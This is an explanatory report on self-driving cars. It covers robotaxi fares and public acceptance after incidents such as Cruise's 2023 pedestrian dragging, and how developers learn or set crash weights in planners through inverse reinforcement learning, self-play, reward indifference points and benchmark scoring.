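| Waymo's premium over Uber | 31% | 13% |
| Waymo's premium over Lyft | 41% | 27% |

Waymo's customers pay more than they would for an Uber, though they would presumably want a discount if they thought Waymo's cars were more dangerous. They may be paying for privacy or a quiet ride, and a rider who tips an Uber driver 13% pays about the same for either service. Obi attributes the early premium to customers seeing a driverless ride as a superior product. Obi's chief executive now thinks the novelty is wearing off, but the price gap with Uber narrowed mostly because Uber raised its fares by $1.89, while Waymo cut its own by only 74 cents.

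The fares also don't cover the costs. Hong reports that Other Bets, the Alphabet division that contains Waymo and several smaller businesses, took in $372 million and lost $2.05 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Tesla's fares are lower still, and it is probably subsidising its rides as well, according to Axios' *Tesla's robotaxis win on price, lose on wait times* (2026). Demand at these prices is real, but investors are helping to pay for the rides.

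Riders react more visibly to the quality of the service than to news about safety. In 2026 Waymo kept its cars off freeways for more than two months, and its weekly rides in California fell to about 288,000 in July and August. They recovered to 357,000 in September, after freeway trips resumed. After one of its cars hit a child in Santa Monica in January, weekly rides still climbed to a peak of about 330,000 in April, although growth had slowed during the first quarter.

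### Cruise in October 2023

Liu and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Liu, Du and Xu in which people judged a crash involving a self-driving car to be more severe, and less acceptable, than an equivalent crash involving an ordinary one. Single crashes also make the news more often than averages do, so a few vivid failures could plausibly turn the public against a fleet with a good record.

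The best-known case is Cruise. In August 2023 California's utilities regulator allowed Cruise and Waymo to charge for rides across San Francisco at all hours, over the city's objections. On 2 October a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. Three weeks later the state's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits. It cited the safety of the cars and said Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Cruise then stopped driverless operations nationwide and recalled 950 cars, and its chief executive resigned. In 2024 NHTSA fined Cruise $1.5 million for leaving the dragging out of its crash reports, and that December General Motors gave up on the robotaxi business.

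If that was a veto, it applied to only one company. Waymo kept its permits in the same city under the same regulators, and in March 2024 the utilities regulator let it expand to Los Angeles and more of the Bay Area. Fear did not rise nationally either. In AAA's annual survey, 68% of drivers were afraid of self-driving vehicles in early 2023 and 66% in early 2024.

Cruise's loss of its permits doesn't settle whether regulators respond to averages or to incidents, because both counted against it. Its cars had been crashing more often per mile than human Uber drivers. Its misrepresentation to officials is more instructive, because a company that had shown them everything at once might have kept some of its permits, or at least recovered them. A safety multiple doesn't measure whether a company is open with regulators.

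### Robotaxis and stopped school buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus that has its stop arm out. In September 2025 a video from Atlanta showed a Waymo driving around one as children got off. NHTSA opened an investigation the following month. The school district in Austin, Texas, counted about 20 such passes in a few months and asked Waymo to stay off the roads when buses were running, but Waymo declined. In December Waymo recalled more than 3,000 cars to correct the software. Austin reported further cases after the fix, and in January 2026 the National Transportation Safety Board opened its own investigation.

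No child was hurt, and the fleet's overall record stayed good. Officials still pursued the fault, much as Koopman and Widen say they should, but did not take the cars off the road. In August 2026, while Waymo's record was under federal scrutiny, California approved a much larger service area covering 18 counties.

The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety suggests that coverage of robotaxis passing school buses, driving through police scenes and making illegal U-turns may have shaped people's doubts, but it did not ask respondents what they had seen. The Atlanta school-bus video cannot explain the fall in trust between 2019 and 2025, because the foundation runs its survey in July or August and the video appeared in September 2025, after the last wave.

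### What acceptance has followed

Average safety has had little visible influence on national opinion. American drivers' trust in full automation fell while Waymo built a record of far fewer injury crashes than human drivers. Most people have never ridden in a Waymo, and very few people read crash statistics. The record matters more to officials, who would find it hard to justify a larger service area for a fleet that crashes more than people do.

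Personal experience is the strongest correlate of comfort in every poll that asked about it, and the British trial suggests that experience causes some of that comfort. But experience can spread only as fast as the service does, and the first riders are the people who least need persuading. Conspicuous failures have quick effects, mainly through regulators, and the amount of damage seems to depend on the company's conduct. Public alarm has appeared and faded more slowly. Fear rose sharply after the deaths of 2018, when almost nobody had ridden in a driverless car, but did not rise after the Cruise incident.

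Stated demands haven't been directly tested, because no company has operated a car at scale that clearly falls short of the safety multiple people say they want while being open about the shortfall. Waymo is between three and six times as safe as human drivers, roughly what people asked for, and it has thrived. Cruise fell far short and collapsed. Both outcomes fit the view that people accept only cars that meet their stated threshold. Cruise's collapse is better explained by its car dragging a pedestrian and by how the company reported the incident, but two companies are too few to be sure. A developer planning a car only one and a half times as safe as human drivers has no precedent to rely on.

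Such a car would also produce more incidents. If automated vehicles drove a tenth of American miles and were five times as safe as human drivers were in 2024, they would still be in crashes that killed about 780 people a year, or two a day. If they were one and a half times as safe, about 2,600 people would die a year, or seven a day. Newspapers could report a death every morning in either case. The safer fleet would save about 1,800 more lives a year, but its operator would still have to explain each crash, and the hardest to explain would be those that any attentive driver would have avoided.

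## Which costs can be learned from human driving and which must be set

After choosing a target, developers still have to turn it into the weights of a cost function. They can get most of what the planner needs on comfort, progress and spacing from recordings of human driving. Those recordings contain very little information about how heavily to weight crashes, so developers have to set that weight another way.

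### Why recordings leave the crash weight open

Engineers can learn a weight from human driving when drivers often face the same trade-off and don't always make the same choice. Someone who brakes gently on most days and harder when running late reveals roughly how much time they must save to accept a hard brake. The recordings show no such variation for crashes, because the drivers in them almost never crash.

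Even the 5.6 million miles of driving in the Waymo study by Baniodeh and colleagues would include only about ten police-reported crashes at the national rate. Those crashes would reveal little about how much drivers want to avoid crashing, since drivers who crash have usually misjudged the risk or stopped paying attention.

Many of the apparent crashes in driving data are errors. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) reports that recorded human drivers appear to collide in 0.61% of scenes in Waymax, a simulator built on Waymo's recordings. At eight seconds a scene, that would be a crash every 22 minutes. In a related test on the same recordings, nearly 30% of pedestrians appear to hit something. Software draws a box around each person and car, and the boxes can overlap even when there was no contact.

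Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning cannot determine a collision weight from driving data that contain no collisions. The fitting rule raises a feature's weight as long as the model's average for that feature is higher than the drivers' average. The drivers' average for collisions is zero, but the model's is always slightly above zero because the formula gives every candidate trajectory some probability. The rule would therefore raise the collision weight forever, so its final value depends on when the engineers stop the fitting or how strongly they penalize large weights.

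An invented example shows how little the data constrain the collision weight. Suppose that in each recorded situation one of 20 candidate trajectories hits another car and the other 19 are equally good. With a collision weight of 10, the model has about a 2.4 in a million chance of picking the crash. Over 10,600 situations, the number Huang and colleagues trained on, it has a 97.5% chance of never picking one. With a weight of 11 million, that chance is practically 100%, so recordings without a crash fit both weights almost equally well. If a second of delay has a weight of 1, the lower collision weight makes a crash as bad as ten seconds of delay, and the higher one makes it as bad as about four months of delay.

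Engineers can use the estimated probability of a crash as a feature instead, since drivers take small risks. But the weight learned for it depends on how likely the drivers thought a crash was, and drivers misjudge that. So what a developer can learn from recordings depends on whether the vehicle should drive as people drive or as safely as people say they want.

| Target | Comfort, progress and spacing | Crash weight |
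|---|---|---|
| Drive as people drive | Learn from recordings | Assume the odds drivers had in mind and calculate it |
| Meet the crash rate people ask for | Learn from recordings, then widen gaps if necessary | Raise it until the estimated crash rate meets the target |
| Drive as passengers want | Learn from passengers' choices between rides | Take it from another source |
| Meet a public standard | Learn from recordings of lawful driving | Calculate it from the official value of a statistical life, or test the car against a reference driver |

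### The indifference-point test

Engineers can check the weight a reward function gives to crashes by calculating its indifference point, the crash rate above which staying parked scores better than driving. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) applies this test to research on reinforcement learning for driving. It compares reaching the destination, crashing halfway there, and never leaving the parking space.

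In the worked example, a completed trip scores 10, staying parked scores −5 and a crash scores −10. If a share $p$ of trips succeed and the rest end in a crash, driving scores $10p - 10(1-p)$ on average, which equals −5 when $p$ is 0.25. Under this reward function, driving would therefore score higher than staying parked even if the car crashed almost three times for every trip it completed. On trips of 1 km, that is one crash every 0.83 km.

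Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 publications and examined ten closely. Nine of the ten gave enough detail to calculate how their reward functions scored trips, and seven of those nine scored a trip that ended in a crash above staying parked. In one of the seven, a collision subtracted ten points and overtaking another car added half a point, so 20 overtakes made up for a crash.

None of the nine reward functions required a car to drive more safely than a drunk American aged 16 or 17. Knox and colleagues roughly estimated that driver's crash rate by multiplying the rate for the age group by 37. Even under the strictest of the nine, a car that crashed 2,000 times as often would have been acceptable.

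Low crash penalties can make training easier. A system that is just starting to learn crashes constantly, and if the penalty for each crash is large, it may learn never to move. Knox and colleagues answer that developers can start with a small penalty and raise it to its true value as the driving improves. All eight research teams that described their process had instead adjusted the reward by trial and error until they were satisfied with how the system drove. Their crash penalties therefore reflect what made training work, and may not match anyone's view of acceptable risk.

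These publications date from 2017 to 2020, and their systems drove almost entirely in simulators, one of them in a racing game. But recent research rewards do little better on the same test. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) give their system 1 point for reaching its goal, −1 for crashing or leaving the road, and 0 otherwise. Parking scores 0, so driving scores better on average as long as more than half of all trips succeed.

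### Deriving a crash weight from a crash rate

A developer can run the test in reverse, starting from a required crash rate and working out the penalty. Let staying parked score 0 and a completed trip score 1. A crash halfway scores $0.5 - C$, which is half a trip's progress minus the crash penalty $C$. With a share $p$ of trips completed, driving and parking score equally when

$$p + (1-p)(0.5 - C) = 0$$

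which rearranges to

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = C - 0.5$$

The left-hand side is the number of completed trips for each crash. The trip that ends in the crash adds another half, so the car drives $C$ trip lengths per crash. If $L$ is the length of a trip in kilometres,

$$\text{km per crash} = C \times L$$

Knox and colleagues doubt that being dropped off halfway is worth half a trip. They would rather use a service that cancelled half its rides than one that always stopped halfway. This objection hardly matters here, because giving the crashed trip no credit changes the result by only half a trip length.

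Suppose trips are 10 km long and human drivers crash once every 800,000 km. This figure is illustrative, but it is close to the 829,000 km per police-reported crash that Cusumano-Towner and colleagues quote for the United States. They also quote an estimate of one crash every 24,800 km for San Francisco.

| Requirement | Km per crash | $C$ for 10 km trips |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco estimate | 24,800 | 2,480 |
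| Illustrative human rate | 800,000 | 80,000 |
| Five times safer than the illustrative rate | 4,000,000 | 400,000 |

The penalty $C$ is meaningful only for a given trip length. Many training scenes are less than 100 metres long. A developer who copied a $C$ of 80,000 into a 100-metre scene would accept one crash per 8,000 km, a hundred times the intended rate.

### Why the indifference point is only a minimum

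A reward that passes this test makes driving worthwhile only if the car crashes less often than the chosen rate. It doesn't determine how carefully the car drives once it is on the road.

The difference between learned and set costs is clearest when the reward is measured in money. Knox and colleagues suggest scoring a trip by how much it changes the expected net profit of everyone affected, with a price on outcomes such as injury and delay. Designers then don't have to find the trade-off between comfort and crashes by trial and error, though some items, such as the harm done by breaking a traffic law, are hard to price. Governments have already priced the largest item, deaths, through the value of a statistical life.

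Suppose a 10 km trip is worth $20 to the passenger after costs. At the official American value of preventing a death, deaths account for about $84,000 of the cost of an average police-reported crash, which equals the value of 4,200 trips. By the formula above, driving is therefore better than staying parked as long as the car goes 42,000 km between crashes, a crash rate 19 times the illustrative human one. Yet at the same $84,000 per crash, the planner at the left turn should wait ten seconds rather than accept a one-in-a-million risk of a crash. A trip is worth much more than the cost of its risk, but the time saved by taking a slightly tighter gap often isn't worth the added risk. Including injuries and damage would raise both the required distance between crashes and the wait that is justified at the turn.

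GIGAFLOW, built by Cusumano-Towner and colleagues, illustrates the same point in training. At 10 metres per second, it loses 4 points for a crash and gains 0.0025 points for each second it keeps moving, so it would make up that loss in 16 km, or sooner with the points for reaching destinations. Judged by the indifference point, this reward is extremely lax. But the trained system drove more than 3 million simulated km between incidents, because avoiding a crash scored better than having one and it had learned to avoid nearly all of them.

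Multiplying the crash weight by five also doesn't make crashes five times rarer. At the left turn, the planner waits if its crash weight is above about 11 million seconds. Raising the weight from 2.8 million to 14 million makes it wait and cuts the chance of a crash by 90%, but raising it from 12 million to 60 million changes nothing because it was already waiting.

Other choices respond more gradually. Suppose that doubling a gap halves the risk, so the risk is $k/g$ for a gap that costs $g$ seconds. The planner minimises

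$$g + \frac{Wk}{g}$$

and the best gap is $\sqrt{Wk}$. A crash weight five times larger makes the gap $\sqrt{5}$, or about 2.2, times wider and the risk 2.2 times lower. If these choices cause 30 of every 100 crashes, and perception errors and other drivers cause the rest, total crashes fall from 100 to about 83.

Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, saw this flattening in simulation. They gave each vehicle randomly chosen penalties for hitting other vehicles and for hitting the edge of the road. Vehicles with a very low edge penalty left the road more often, but raising the penalty above a quarter of the maximum made no difference.

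The collision penalties show how much a vehicle's safety also depends on other drivers. Vehicles with penalties in the lowest tenth of the range were involved in 49% of the collisions, though only about 19% of all possible pairs include such a vehicle. These pairs crashed about four times as often as other pairs, and the size of the other vehicle's penalty made little difference. Sisask and colleagues suggest that avoiding a collision takes cooperation, which limits what one careful driver can do.

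A developer who wants a car that is five times safer therefore has to estimate its crash rate, change the weight, and estimate again. Changing the weight may never be enough if most of the remaining crashes come from perception errors or from other people.

### Shifting a learned style towards caution

Developers can start with a driving style learned from people and make it more cautious. In 2023 Schrum and colleagues did this by lowering a driver's predicted score on a questionnaire about aggressive driving. They designed the change to preserve the driver's other habits, including the shortest distance the driver keeps to the car ahead, so the more cautious car may be calmer to ride in but have no more room to stop in an emergency. A separate controller kept the following distance safe, so the system still relied on limits that engineers had set. The questionnaire score also has no known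 relationship to crash rates, so nobody can say how far to lower it to make a car twice as safe.

Changing the demonstrations can have a larger effect on crashes. *When an Evaluation Rule Writes Training Labels* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2024 experiment by Zimmerlin and colleagues, who trained networks to copy a program that drives in the CARLA simulator. Adjusting how the program braked for pedestrians cut the networks' pedestrian collisions about fourfold, though the program's own rate did not change. A habit that is safe for a demonstrator can be dangerous for a less skilled imitator, which is a reason to consider more than the demonstrator's safety record when choosing demonstrations.

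### Fitting costs to passengers' ratings

Fitting the planner to passengers' choices avoids the mismatch that Basu and colleagues found between how people drive and how they want to be driven. It doesn't help set the crash weight, because passengers' ratings contain even fewer crashes than driving recordings do.

Ratings are also awkward to optimise. Knox and colleagues point out that passengers may be too busy to answer a survey after every ride and that their answers may be biased. They suggest that repeat use of the service may be better evidence. They also note that passengers get frightened when a driver brakes later than they would have, even if the driver had seen the hazard all along. A planner could reasonably brake earlier just to reassure them. The passengers' fear is a comfort cost, and a developer who recorded it as a crash risk would count the danger twice.

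Schrum and colleagues cite a method by Ling and colleagues that adjusts a car's driving style during the ride according to passengers' emotional responses. This removes the need for a survey, but it makes the car's behaviour depend even more on what passengers happen to notice.

### Self-play without human data

In self-play, a system learns by driving among copies of itself in a simulator, without recordings of human driving. It earns points for reaching its destination and loses them for crashing. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues at Apple trained GIGAFLOW this way over 1.6 billion simulated km, in under ten days on one eight-processor machine.

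The researchers gave every simulated driver its own random weights for collisions, comfort, red lights and lane position, so the system learned a range of styles from timid to reckless. Engineers can pick a style by setting the weights, without retraining the system. For the test in which the cars drove 3 million km between incidents, the researchers set the collision penalty to the top of its range.

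That distance is nearly four times the 829,000 km that American drivers cover per police-reported crash, even though the test counted any contact or departure from the road as an incident. But the other cars in the test were copies of the same careful driver, and each car received its neighbours' exact positions from the simulator. GIGAFLOW also beat the best specialised systems on three benchmarks built by other researchers, although it had never trained on human driving. This is good evidence that a system can learn to drive competently without demonstrations, at least in simulation.

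A system that drives well among copies of itself may not drive well among people. Sisask and colleagues built a similar system for the Estonian city of Tartu, with networks about a tenth the size of GIGAFLOW's. In 63 scenes, they sent one car along a main road and another towards it from a side road with a give-way line. The cars never collided, but the car on the main road gave way 59% of the time. Hiding the lines from the system changed the outcome in only one scene. Two copies can settle who goes first by any rule they share, but a human driver on the main road would expect the other car to stop.

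The Tartu system stopped for 39% of pedestrians waiting at a crosswalk and drove across in front of 15% of those already walking. The red-light penalty applied only to crossing the line in the car's own lane, so the car sometimes went around the line through the oncoming lane. Some of these failures come from the reward, which had no term for pedestrians' right of way and no penalty for ignoring give-way lines. Larger networks might fix others, since GIGAFLOW ran very few red lights. Sisask and colleagues expect that some rules will need extra rewards or human data.

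Cornelisse and colleagues measured how much human data it takes. They first trained a small network to imitate drivers. They then trained a second system by self-play, penalising it for actions to which the first network assigned low probability. They tested the second system among replays of recorded human traffic and counted the collisions it caused.

| Training method | Human driving used | Scenes with an at-fault collision |
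|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 30 minutes | 12.5% |
| Imitation | 52 days | 1.6% |
| Self-play | None | 2.1% |
| Self-play with an imitator | 30 minutes | 0.7% |
| Self-play with an imitator | 3 hours | 0.6% |
| Self-play with an imitator | 30 hours | 0.8% |

Adding half an hour of human driving data to self-play cut collisions by two thirds, and more data made little difference. The remaining collisions were also milder. The impact changed the vehicle's speed by more than 15 mph in 23% of collisions under pure self-play, compared with 2% with the imitator.

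In this experiment, adding human data made the car more cautious. It followed at greater distances, cut in less and gave way at junctions. Reinforcement learning usually gives less weight to later rewards, so a car trained purely by self-play reaches its goal as fast as it can unless it has another reason to slow down.

The system learned spacing and manners from half an hour of human driving and crash avoidance from billions of simulated moments, while the researchers chose the crash penalty. This split is close to the one a developer would want. But the replayed cars couldn't react to the system, and its at-fault collision rate rose to between 2.1% and 2.8% in the 200 hardest scenes.

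Other groups rely on human driving data to different degrees. *SPACeR* (2025) keeps self-play close to a much larger model of human driving, because systems that only maximise a reward may coordinate badly with people. *SHRED* (2026) uses no recordings and trains cars, pedestrians and cyclists together, each with their own rewards.

Developers can also leave the learned costs unchanged and either add a collision penalty in a later stage of training, as NVIDIA does, or screen the planner's proposals against fixed safety rules, as PlusAI (2026) does in its self-driving trucks.

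### How benchmarks score the human driver

Researchers choose between planners largely by benchmark scores, so a benchmark's formula also contains a view of how to weigh crashes against progress. *NAVSIM* (2024) introduced a widely used benchmark that scores safety, comfort and progress instead of likeness to the recorded driver. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) gives the formula:

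$$\text{score} = N \times D \times \frac{5T + 2K + 5P}{12}$$

$N$ drops from 1 to 0 if the planner causes a collision, or to one half in some cases, and $D$ drops to 0 if the planner leaves the drivable area. $T$ measures how well it avoids near misses, $K$ comfort, and $P$ progress.

Multiplying a scene's score by zero after a crash doesn't ban crashes absolutely, because the benchmark averages scores over thousands of scenes. Suppose a planner is perfect except that it makes 80% of the possible progress, which gives it 0.917. If a bolder version makes 90%, it scores 0.958 in the scenes where it doesn't crash. It could crash in 4% of scenes and still have the higher average. A developer who tuned a planner only to raise this average would accept a crash in every 23 short scenes to gain another 10% of the possible progress.

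In *Driving on Registers* (2026), the recorded human driver scores 94.8 out of 100 and loses points almost only on progress, with a score of 87.5. The benchmark measures progress against a program that knows exactly where everything is, and by this standard people drive too slowly. The paper's best planner scores 94.6, with more progress than the human and slightly more collisions. The human's perfect safety score is partly due to selection, because the benchmark's designers removed scenes in which the human scored below 0.8, in part to get rid of errors in the data.

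The second version of the benchmark adds rules on lane keeping, traffic lights and driving on the correct side of the road. If the recorded driver broke a rule, the benchmark excuses the planner for breaking the same rule in that scene. Drivers sometimes have good reason to leave their lane, such as a parked van. *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2025), which introduced the exemption, says it prevents false alarms but warns that human driving "is not always a gold standard for safety". According to *CodeWAM* (2026), a correction to the software means the exemption now covers only the original recorded scenes, not the artificial continuations that the benchmark generates from them.

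The exemption has more effect when developers use the scoring program to produce training data. Guo and colleagues examined labels for 103,288 scenes, each with 16,384 candidate manoeuvres. The recorded driver had failed at least one rule in 12.2% of the scenes, and in those scenes the program marked every candidate as passing any rule the driver had failed.

| Rule the recorded driver failed | Scenes |
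|---|---|
| Lane keeping | 9,982 |
| Traffic lights | 2,156 |
| Driving on the correct side | 876 |
| Avoiding near misses | 18 |
| Avoiding at-fault collisions | 10 |

Most of this concerns lane position, and collisions are very rarely excused. The traffic-light figure probably overstates how often drivers ran red lights. In about half of those scenes every candidate failed, even those that braked, which suggests that the car had already reached the line or the data had the wrong colour for the light.

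A planner trained on the labels still learns less about lane keeping than it could. In ordinary scenes, the trained network typically ranked a candidate that kept the rule above one that broke it 98% of the time, but in the excused scenes it did so only 71% of the time. Guo and colleagues then trained it a little further on labels without the exemption. Lane keeping improved by 2.5 to 3.5 points on the affected test scenes, but the car's plans became less consistent from one moment to the next, and the overall score didn't clearly change.

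Benchmarks also weigh faults differently. As Cusumano-Towner and colleagues point out, the CARLA benchmark penalizes running a red light nearly as heavily as hitting a vehicle, while the nuPlan benchmark ignores red lights and penalizes hard braking. In Waymo's contest for simulated road users, which rewards realism, a perfect entry would have to crash whenever the recorded person did. Reproducing crashes is sensible when simulating traffic but a bad goal for a planner, so a developer can't use "performs like the human" as a target without checking what the benchmark counts.

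### What too much caution costs

Raising the crash weight makes sense only while the added caution prevents more harm than it causes. The harm that is easiest to overlook is the delay to people outside the car. At the left turn, a planner that uses the official value of a statistical life waits if it ignores the cars behind it, but takes the five-second gap if it counts the delay to just one of them. If a developer leaves out that delay, the car will hold up traffic to spare its passenger a tiny risk.

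Cautious cars can also get stuck. When Sisask and colleagues set every penalty in their system to its maximum, it became blocked in 17% of scenarios in the CARLA simulator. In some, the system pulled out to pass a vehicle as another came towards it, and it and the oncoming vehicle both braked and stayed stopped. More caution would not have helped there, or in the scenarios where the system stopped halfway round a tight turn despite having room to finish, probably because it had never been trained on such roads.

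Sudden or unexpected braking makes a collision from behind more likely. Three of the 15 collisions with other vehicles in the same tests were of this kind, too few to show that caution alone was the cause. On real roads, rear-end crashes are also the type Waymo has reduced least, mostly because other drivers hit its cars. A score that counts only collisions the planner would be to blame for, as NAVSIM's does, gives little reward for preventing these crashes.

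Slower trips are the easiest cost to measure but the hardest to judge. With the imitator added, the system that Cornelisse and colleagues trained took an average of 6.4 seconds to finish a scene, 68% longer than the 3.8 seconds it took with pure self-play. But the self-play version drove at speeds no person would choose, so most of the added time came from returning to normal driving.

Driving more safely doesn't always take more time. In Waymax, GIGAFLOW covered 7% more distance than the recorded drivers and had a lower collision rate, 0.43% against 0.61%, though errors in the data account for many of the collisions in both rates.
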